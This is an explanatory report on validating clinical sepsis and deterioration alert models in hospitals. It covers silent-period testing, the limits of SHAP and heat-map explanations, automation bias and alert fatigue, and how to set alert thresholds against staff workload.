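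Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study left out patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the other 70%, or about 42% of all the cases there. A hospital with a slower laboratory might exclude an even larger share of its cases, and the AUROC would not reflect this.

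These results came from live use, so the alerts may have affected them. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running their Massachusetts study as a silent period, with the scores hidden from staff. They repeated Kamran's check under Sepsis-3. The AUROC did not fall when they removed scores generated after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed those generated after the first lactate order. Average precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed, so it is hard to say how much the model relied on the lactate order.

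In the same study, accuracy also depended on where the patient was. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A rapid response team mostly sees ward patients, so it should ask for the ward figure rather than the hospital's average.

The least favourable results come from a silent period at three hospitals near Boston, which used the new version without retraining it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays in two ways. Counting one score per stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

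The first method makes the model look better than it is because it treats septic and non-septic patients differently. For septic patients, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alerts earlier in the stay. For other patients, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alert.

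However, the hour-by-hour figure may understate how well the model performs. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, individual predictions had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Retraining probably explains some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so giving higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, did not improve the model's result. To know what its nurses will experience, a hospital should still count the individual alerts they will have to answer.

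### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke's deep-learning model did much better than the first Epic model when researchers tested it at another health system. Valan and colleagues ran it on the records of 205,005 visits to Summa Health's four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, close to its 0.943 at Duke in 2018. Riahi, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* that accuracy also varied little between ethnic groups.

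The model's ability to rank patients carried over from a university hospital in North Carolina to community emergency departments in Ohio, even during the pandemic. This counts against any claim that a model works only where its developers trained it. But several of Duke's developers took part in the study, and nobody could have known the result without testing the model there.

The transfer was probably easier because Duke had tested the model on emergency patients and Summa also used it on emergency patients, and because sepsis that patients already have on arrival seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward. Michigan's study of the Epic model, by contrast, covered the whole hospital stay. Epic's second version also reached about 0.90 in emergency departments, so Summa's result is not clear evidence that deep learning transfers better than other methods.

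The AUROC is also a poor guide to how many alerts Summa's staff would get. Average precision was between 0.18 and 0.25, so most alerts would be false at many of the thresholds Summa might choose. The study did not test the rapid response nurses, phone calls and monthly committee meetings that Duke relied on, and Summa would have to set up its own. Riahi and colleagues conclude that the model still needs prospective studies of its effect on patients.

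### From old records to every ward

Under the third view, a study like Summa's is only the first of four stages. The hospital should decide what results would be good enough before it sees them, and move to the next stage only if the study achieves them.

| Stage | Question | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on local records | Does the model rank this hospital's patients well before doctors act? | It does no better than the current score at the same number of alerts, or little better than chance before the first order |
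| Silent period | Does it do as well on live data, and how many alerts would staff get? | Every threshold either misses too many cases or sends more alerts than the team can answer |
| Limited launch | Do staff act on the alerts, and do patients get better care? | Treatment starts no sooner, or many more patients without sepsis get antibiotics |
| Full launch | Does the benefit hold on every ward, and does it last? | Accuracy or patient care falls below a limit the hospital chose in advance |

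A retrospective test costs little and puts no patient at risk, but it can make a model seem to give alerts earlier than it would in use. The record may date a blood result from when the nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it an hour later. A model tested on old records would use that result before it was available. In a silent period, the model has only the data that has already arrived.

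The silent period also lets a hospital choose a threshold for each group of patients. In Massachusetts, the best-balanced threshold was 9 across all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Even at 18, the model would have flagged 36% of them, with a PPV of about 20%. A rapid response team could decide from these figures that it had too few staff to respond, and the hospital could abandon the alert before sending any false ones. Duke also used its silent period to agree on how many alerts one nurse could handle.

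During the limited launch, the hospital should ideally choose at random which patients or wards get the alert, to avoid the weakness of before-and-after studies. A contributor to AJMC, an American journal on managed care, describes a trial of this kind with Epic's alert. Over five months, the hospital assigned about 600 patients to standard sepsis care, with or without the alert. The team then concluded that it would be unethical not to use the alert. Many hospitals could run a quick trial like this, but 600 patients are far too few to show whether the alert reduces deaths.

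Testing continues after full launch because patients, treatments and record-keeping change, which can make a model less accurate even if it passed every earlier stage.

### Can a small hospital do this?

Many hospitals have no data scientists. Wong and colleagues note that health systems often introduce sepsis models without validating them themselves. Requiring every hospital to test an alert first could keep useful alerts out of the hospitals with the fewest specialists, where they might help most.

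Small hospitals also have few cases on which to test an alert. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about nine a month each. In a two-month silent period, one such hospital would see about 19 cases. If the model caught 15 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 57% to 92%.

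The hospital would learn much more about its false alerts, because there would be many of them. Each of the two hospitals had about 1,000 visits a month. If a fifth of patients crossed the threshold, as they did across the whole Massachusetts system, the alert would flag about 400 patients during a two-month silent period at either one, which is plenty to estimate the workload and the PPV.

A small hospital could also borrow some figures from larger ones and adjust them for how common sepsis is among its own patients:

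PPV = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Across the Massachusetts system, the model flagged 82% of patients with sepsis and 19% of those without it. Since 2.9% of patients had sepsis, the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, was 11%. At the two small hospitals, only 0.9% of patients had sepsis. If the model flagged the same shares of patients with and without sepsis there, the PPV would be just under 4%, and staff would check about 27 flagged patients to find one case. The real figure might be better, since patients at small hospitals are often less ill and the model may flag fewer of those without sepsis, but the hospital would know to check this before it bought the alert.

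Sharing the work would help more. The Massachusetts system tested the model for all nine of its hospitals at once. Wong and colleagues had each site run the same analysis on its own records, so no patient data left the site, and then combined the results. Independent small hospitals could do the same if a company or regional group supplied the analysis. They would still need someone to read the results, but a hospital that can't spare anyone to review a list of alerts for two months would probably also struggle to notice if the model failed later.

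### What a silent period leaves out

Nobody responds to a silent alert, so a silent period can't show whether nurses will trust the alerts, whether doctors will over-treat, or whether staff will start to ignore them. An accurate model may fail because its alerts reach people who are too busy to act, and a mediocre one may help by reminding staff to look again at a patient. Dutta and colleagues accept that a model that performs well in a silent period may not benefit patients.

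This is a good argument against going straight from a silent period to full launch, and it is why the third stage exists. It is a weaker argument for skipping the silent period, because accuracy is harder to measure once staff can see the alerts. If a doctor treats a flagged patient early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the record shows a false alert. If a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics for a flagged patient who has no infection but whose organs are failing for another reason, the record may show a correct alert. The first error lowers the PPV and the second raises it, and a hospital with no silent results for comparison can't tell which effect is larger.

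## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong alerts?

A hospital that tests an alerting model on its own patients may learn that most of the model's alerts will be false, but the nurse who answers an alert still has to judge whether that one is right. To help, many developers add the kind of explanation that Rudin criticises to an opaque model's alerts. Clinicians like these explanations and can read them, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong alerts.

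### How software divides a score among its inputs

The most common explanations use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the risk score. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), adds the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model uses only lactate and blood pressure, and gives these invented risks for one patient:

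| Inputs the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Lactate only | 15% |
| Blood pressure only | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

If lactate is added first, it raises the predicted risk by 10 percentage points, and blood pressure then raises it by 25. If blood pressure is added first, it raises the risk by 5 points, and lactate then raises it by 30. Lactate's SHAP value is the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and blood pressure's is the average of 25 and 5, which is 15. Adding both values to the starting risk of 5% gives the 40% that triggered the alert.

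For a model with n inputs, the SHAP value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the predicted risk when the model has only those inputs. A model with 34 inputs has about 17 billion possible sets, so the software usually has to approximate the sum. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software often fills the gaps with values from other patients. Some of the resulting combinations would never occur in a real person. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations but recommends keeping such unrealistic cases out of the calculation, because they can make SHAP misleading.

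A nurse can't use a screen showing "lactate +20, blood pressure +15" like a NEWS chart, even though they look alike. If the laboratory withdraws the lactate result because the sample was damaged, subtracting its 20 points from the 40% risk leaves 20%, but the model gives 10% without lactate. Most of the increase came from the two readings occurring together, and SHAP splits that part evenly between them.

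SHAP values also don't identify causes. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive care patient whose predicted risk of death was 84%, with 31 points contributed by the ratio of CRP, a marker of inflammation, to the blood protein albumin. An albumin infusion would lower that ratio, and probably the prediction, even if it didn't help the patient. *To explain or not to explain* warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes.

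Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and fits a simple model to their scores. Its explanations can change depending on how the software alters the data, according to *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a cancer care review.

Some recurrent networks offer attention weights instead. Such a network calculates its score from a weighted average of its memory at every hour of the stay:

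summary = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_T h_T

Each h is the network's memory at one hour, and the weights a add up to 1. If a display showed that hour 12 had a weight of 0.6, the nurse would not know which vital sign mattered at that hour, or whether it raised or lowered the score. The high weight might reflect a fever at hour 3 that was still in the memory.

None of these methods checks whether the prediction is right. The SHAP values for a false alert add up to its score just as exactly as those for a true one. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) mentions a study in which explanation tools produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. The software also explains only the alerts it sends, so staff get no help with patients the model has missed.

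### Accurate and biased models in the same experiment

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Participants judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

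Half the participants also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these older patients.

Without any model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

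| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even at the favourable end, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no model.

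Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than accurate predictions raised it. Based on the figures in the table, a model without explanations would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. These rough estimates suggest that a hospital would gain more by finding and removing a model's systematic errors than by expecting staff to spot them.

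Other studies of medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% with explanations added, but the second increase was not significant. Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions when parts of the chest X-rays were highlighted than when they saw only the model's output. They also became more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. So explanations can work, at least for experts who can check the highlighted area themselves.

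### Explanations for sepsis and deterioration

A rapid response nurse usually gets a list of vital signs and blood tests rather than a heat map. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested SHAP with 24 intensive care clinicians, who each decided on fluids and blood pressure drugs for four real sepsis patients. The clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient and only a recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five variables that most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw five alternative treatments with the model's rating of each.

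Participants found the advice more useful with the SHAP chart and said it gave them more confidence in their decisions. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation. Their choices would have matched the advice 33% of the time if they hadn't seen it. Seven participants ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Twelve adapted it, for example by accepting the fluids but delaying the drug.

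The charts led some clinicians to question the model. One had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a large vein, but the chart showed that it depended on a kidney test. Another rejected the advice because the chart showed no sensible reason to choose fluids. Nobody could tell whether these doubts were justified because the cases had no agreed right answer. Clinicians also always saw the plain recommendation before the explanation, so practice could have affected the results.

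More recent studies of alerts have mostly measured what clinicians think of explanations. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed real cases to 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians. The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen that displayed them. This suggests that ward staff can understand SHAP values. But the main outcomes were whether participants could read the values and whether they felt they understood the tool better, not whether they could tell a right result from a wrong one.

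Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help them catch wrong alerts. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment by Nagendran and others that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much those explanations influenced them.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed participants explanations of the same alert from two methods. In one case, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the ward's alarm, but none of the second method's factors matched it. Most participants weren't troubled by such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate. They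 said they would assess the patient anyway.

Treating the explanation as optional is sensible when an alert is correct, and the researchers chose only correct alerts. When an alert is false, a nurse who does this will also pay little attention to signs in the explanation that the model is wrong. But a nurse who always assesses the patient doesn't need the explanation to find out that the patient is well.

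### Trusting an alert too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of looking carefully for other evidence. Its opposite is undue dismissal, when staff reject good advice because it comes from a computer or because they are already sure of their own view.

Experiments on automation bias have found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. A hospital alert with a PPV of 20% would not build trust in this way, so automation bias may be a greater danger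 with alerts that are usually right.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones.

A doctor may make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion is not always automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is unusual in measuring this. Doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the hidden condition, researchers could have attributed all 29 errors to the AI.

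The evidence that clinicians wrongly dismiss sepsis alerts is less direct. *Tempo* (2025) describes a team that replaced an alert that detected existing sepsis with one that predicted it. The first version mostly found patients whom staff were already watching or treating. The second led to fewer changes in care, perhaps because the patients still looked stable and staff had no set action to take. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports figures that appear to come from the second version. In a survey covering 362 alerts, 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other prescribers said an alert had changed the patient's care.

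Those shares are low, but many of the alerts were probably false, and clinicians are right to dismiss false alerts. Better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment with 223 dermatologists, which the pilot study of nurses cites for comparison. The dermatologists followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but relied mostly on their own judgement in both cases.

Explanations may make clinicians less likely to dismiss good advice but more likely to accept wrong advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared three ways of presenting advice to 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products. The doctors accepted advice more readily with an explanation in clinical terms than with SHAP values alone or no explanation.

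A second experiment on sepsis treatment suggests that doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases in which the AI often performed poorly. Experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Physicians working alone chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and those who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. If the second group had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

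The physicians showed some automation bias, as they were more likely to choose a treatment when it was recommended, whether it was good or bad. But when the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Other physicians saw either a list of two or three options to consider or a list of treatments to avoid, and neither format led to better choices than working alone.

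### False hope or a useful check?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust, or to expose bias, when a clinician is deciding about one patient. They recommend that hospitals and developers rely on rigorous validation instead, and advise against requiring explanations. Rudin's point is that an explanation may not match the model. Ghassemi and colleagues add that even when it does, the clinician has to decide whether the explanation makes sense, often with only intuition to go on.

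Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, a clinician can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same pixels. A blood glucose reading has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. The pneumonia model's bias might have been easier to catch if the screen had shown "age over 80" instead of highlighting thin bones.

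That is a fair criticism of applying Jabbour's results to ward alerts, but most false deterioration alerts probably don't have absurd reasons. A patient with a fast pulse, a mild fever and a raised lactate may recover without needing intensive care, and the explanation for the alert would list three real abnormalities. A SHAP list would be more useful where the main factor is a faulty reading, a finding the nurse knows is harmless, or an order a doctor has already placed. Nobody seems to have measured what share of false alerts fall into these groups.

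The case for explanations is stronger when developers use them. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before testing it on patients, and that staff can report odd ones. One odd explanation may mean little, but if a blood culture order is the main factor in hundreds of alerts, developers know that the model is probably repeating doctors' suspicions. Developers can use explanations this way alongside validation, and Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace it.

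Hatherley and colleagues think explanations do more to justify a decision when clinicians also know how reliable the system is and who built it. A list of factors might have saved Duke's nurses some of the time they spent looking for reasons in the chart. But a nurse with such a list will also be more persuasive when the alert is false. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinicians, because people trust data in black and white over someone's intuition. With a PPV as low as Duke's, nurses would be using a plausible list of factors to argue for the wrong conclusion in most calls.

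### What a nurse can check without an explanation

Much of what would expose a wrong alert doesn't depend on how the model works:

- **The age and source of each reading.** A time next to every value would show that the lactate is twelve hours old, or that a pulse came from a monitor that keeps losing contact. The nurse can then repeat the measurement.
- **The recent trend.** A score that jumped after a single new reading is worth checking against that reading. A score that has climbed for six hours along with the breathing rate is harder to dismiss.
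- **Known blind spots.** Duke's Model Facts sheet warned that accuracy was uncertain for a second episode of sepsis in the same stay. An alert could display such a warning whenever it applied to the patient.
- **Past PPV on this ward.** Staff could see how many recent alerts at a similar score were right.

Past PPV, the share of earlier alerts that were right, gives the nurse a starting point for interpreting a bedside check. Suppose 15 of every 100 alerts on a ward are right, and the nurse's check raises concern about 12 of those 15 patients and about 17 of the other 85 (invented figures). The chance that an alert is right then rises from 15% to 41% (12 in 29) if the check raises concern, and falls to 4% (3 in 71) if it doesn't.

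A clinician's check adds most when it uses evidence the model doesn't have. In the 2023 study of sepsis advice, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, the next step would be to "walk into the room, do a leg raise, do a ultrasound".

A single ward may take months to collect enough alerts for a reliable PPV. If 8 of its first 40 alerts were right, the true PPV could plausibly be between 10% and 35%. The hospital could combine similar wards until it had more data, and should show how many alerts each PPV is based on.

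Researchers have barely tested whether showing this information helps. The clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted trends and some measure of the model's certainty. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* also supports showing how readings and their influence on the model change over time, but it examined preferences and concerned decisions about putting patients on ventilators. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included a group who saw the algorithm's performance figures, but all the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the figures would help anyone reject a wrong result.

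A hospital could run a better test using alerts saved from its silent period, once it knows which were right. It could randomly assign nurses to see the score alone, the score with a SHAP chart, or the score with timed readings and the ward's past PPV. It would count both the false alerts each group dismissed and the true alerts each group acted on. Counting only dismissed false alerts would favour any display that made nurses more sceptical of every alert.

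## Can thresholds keep the number of alerts manageable?

Someone has to take the time to check each alert, whatever the screen shows beside it. A hospital can reduce that work by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more patients. It can also keep the threshold and pause repeat alerts or filter alerts before they go out, but staff may then miss a patient who is getting worse.

### Why most alerts are false

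Suppose an early warning system monitors 100 patients for ten days, for a total of 1,000 patient-days, and patients deteriorate on 20 of them. At the current threshold, the system has a sensitivity of 80%, so it sends 16 correct alerts. Its specificity is 90%, so it also sends alerts on 10% of the other 980 patient-days, which adds 98 false alerts. The table compares this threshold with a higher one.

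| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Correct alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
| All alerts | 114 | 41 |
| PPV | 14% | 29% |
| Missed deteriorations | 4 | 8 |
| Review time at 15 minutes an alert | 28.5 hours | about 10 hours |

The higher threshold doubles the PPV and saves about 18 hours of review, but the system misses four more patients. The lower threshold would produce 73 extra alerts, of which 4 would be correct, so staff would spend about 4.5 hours reviewing alerts for each additional patient found. The PPV of these extra alerts is well below the overall 14%, which averages them with the better ones.

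Most of the alerts are false because deterioration is rare. If patients deteriorated on 200 of the 1,000 days, the lower threshold would have a PPV of 67% with the same sensitivity and specificity. An alert system that works well in intensive care can therefore produce mostly false alerts on an ordinary ward.

Lists of single triggers have the same problem. *Threshold Vital Sign Abnormalities as Triggers for Rapid Response Activation* describes a hospital where patients' vital signs crossed the calling limits 4,739 times, while staff called the rapid response team 120 times. Crossing any limit had a PPV of 9.2% for an adverse event during the stay. Nurses evidently used their own judgement to filter out most of the crossings. The researchers thought that if calls were automatic, "we would immediately overwhelm our current resources to respond."

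### When nurses stop responding

Duke's earlier NEWS alert, which went to the patient's own nurse through the electronic record, had no such filter. Duke researchers compared 42,402 patients from the year before the launch with 42,920 from a year after it, at the university hospital and a community hospital. The system sent 175,357 alerts, or about four for every patient treated after the launch. An unplanned move to intensive care or a death followed within 12 hours of 2.2% of alerts at the university hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital. A nurse at the university hospital would have had to check about 45 alerts to find one such patient.

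The nurses generally ignored the alerts. The rate of intensive care transfer or death did not change significantly at either hospital, with adjusted hazard ratios of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05). A modest benefit is possible, since the intervals include reductions of up to 16% and 23%. But the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes the alert as a failure that caused significant fatigue among frontline nurses.

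Nurses cancelled 63.4% of these alerts, but that is not the share that were false. If only 2% to 7% of alerts came before a serious event, nurses must have left many false ones uncancelled. HIMSS, an organisation that rates hospitals' digital records, reports more than 5.5 false sepsis alerts at Duke for every correct one. That is a PPV of at most 15%, but for sepsis rather than for deterioration in general.

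Cancelled alerts don't prove fatigue either. Futoma and colleagues blamed the cancellations on poor training and low specificity as well as fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, points out that staff may override an alert because it is a duplicate or for good clinical reasons. It would be better evidence of fatigue if staff responded less often to correct alerts as the total number of alerts rose.

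*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes the closest evidence, a survey-based study in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. However, these were self-reports, and the nurses with the most alerts may also have had the sickest patients and the least time.

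Research on wearable monitors also suggests that too many alerts do harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. Some staff ignored alarms and others switched them off. Wearable monitors take readings far more often than ward nurses do, so these effects may be stronger than those of a typical early warning system.

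Staff can miss an alert for reasons unrelated to how many they get. In a comparison of two ways of sending severe sepsis alerts, staff acknowledged 3% of 148 alerts in the electronic record and 51% of 156 simulated alerts sent as text pages. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another reason. Some felt little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that an alert is working.

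Some evidence favours NEWS alerts. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* reports that adverse events fell from 6.06% to 5.51% of stays at another hospital after it introduced an electronic version of NEWS. This was a before-and-after study, and the season may explain part of the fall, because the first period ran from October to February and the last from September to December.

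### Choosing the threshold

A hospital can choose a threshold by fixing the sensitivity. For example, it might require the system to catch 80% of deteriorations and accept however many alerts that produces. This makes sense if checking an alert takes seconds or if the hospital can add staff to match the workload, but neither is true for a rapid response team with a fixed number of nurses.

A hospital can instead fix the PPV, for example by requiring that one alert in three be correct, which would give staff a good reason to take each alert seriously. In Wigan, Joshi and colleagues went further and chose the threshold that gave the highest PPV. But a system can reach a high PPV by flagging only patients who are obviously very ill, whom staff are probably treating already.

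Net benefit makes the trade-off explicit by subtracting a penalty for each false alert. In the worked example, the lower threshold adds 4 correct alerts and 69 false ones, so it is the better choice only if the hospital would accept more than 17 false alerts to find one more deteriorating patient. But the formula gives every false alert the same penalty, even though a false alert causes little disruption on a quiet afternoon and much more when the only available nurse is at another patient's bedside.

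The fourth method starts from the number of alerts the team can review. If nurses have 10 hours for reviews per 1,000 patient-days and each review takes 15 minutes, they can handle 40 alerts. The hospital then picks the lowest threshold that keeps the number of alerts within that limit.

When a hospital caps the number of alerts, a better model catches more patients for the same amount of work. In the 2018 test by Bedoya and colleagues, the MGP-RNN caught over three times as many sepsis cases as NEWS at three alerts an hour, but it still missed a quarter of all cases. The cap keeps alerts to a number staff can review, but a hospital that can't accept that many missed cases needs more reviewers or a better model.

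*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that staff agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they will tolerate only two a day and want at least one in three to be useful, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert, and the positive predictive value (PPV) must be at least 33%. Agreeing on these limits first makes it harder for developers to choose a threshold afterwards that makes the model look good and call the workload reasonable.

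Staff can still get too many alerts at particular hours when the daily total is within budget, because alerts tend to arrive together, for instance when the laboratory returns the morning's blood results. A hospital should therefore check the busiest hours of its silent period as well as the average.

### A Korean test of an alert cap

The most detailed recent comparison of thresholds comes from a 708-bed hospital in Yongin, South Korea. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested VC-MAES, a deep-learning model that scores ward patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of deteriorating within six hours. They used records of 48,790 admissions between March 2020 and December 2022, during which 182 patients had a cardiac arrest and 524 moved unexpectedly to intensive care. Six of the 12 researchers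 work for AITRICS, the company that sells the model.

The researchers compared a cap with several statistical rules. One rule, Youden's index, selects the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of each equal weight, which works poorly when events are rare. In the worked example, one more point of specificity avoids about ten false alerts, while one more point of sensitivity detects an average of 0.2 more patients. Another rule maximises the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV.

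The researchers limited alerts to a range of 3 to 10 per 100 patient-days, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Thresholds from 23 to 39 kept the alert rate within this range. They chose 29, which gave the highest sensitivity with specificity above 95%.

| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | Alerts per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-MAES, Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
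| VC-MAES, alert cap | 29 | 59% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| VC-MAES, F1 score | 60 | 19% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |
| NEWS, alert cap | 7 | 38% | 6.3 | 242 minutes |

If every bed in the hospital were full and monitored, the threshold set by Youden's index would produce about 136 alerts a day, or 34 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The cap would reduce this to about 45 alerts and 11 hours of work. It would also shorten the average warning by 36 minutes, which seems minor compared with the drop in sensitivity. The F1 threshold would create almost no work for the team.

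The sensitivities, however, are shares of observations rather than patients. The 706 deteriorations produced 7,425 observations that the model should have flagged. If a patient's score crossed the threshold at only one of ten observations before a cardiac arrest, staff would have got an alert, but the researchers would have counted nine misses. The share of patients flagged in time is therefore probably higher than 59%. The PPV at this threshold, 2.9%, is also a share of observations, so it is a poor guide to how many alerts would be correct.

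The comparison with NEWS is less clear than it looks in the table because many observations lacked the data for one score or the other. Among observations with enough data to calculate every score, VC-MAES had a sensitivity of 52%, compared with 23% for NEWS, but it also sent more alerts (9.7 per 100 patient-days, compared with 7.1). Some of its higher sensitivity probably came from those extra alerts. Its alert rate was close to the upper limit of the cap in this subset, although it was only 6.4 in the full data.

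The cap came from earlier studies of other hospitals. The researchers did not measure how many alerts staff in Yongin could review, and they left out patients with COVID-19 or do-not-resuscitate orders, some of whom would trigger alerts in ordinary use. Another hospital could copy the method, but it should time its own reviews before setting the range. The study can't show whether the cap helps patients, because it used only past records.

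In *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors at a Busan hospital responded to alerts for 830 ward patients during a national shortage of doctors. Each patient's DeepCARS score had reached the hospital's threshold of 91. Doctors consulted a specialist, moved the patient to intensive care or decided to forgo life-sustaining treatment in 489 cases. They only observed the other 341 patients.

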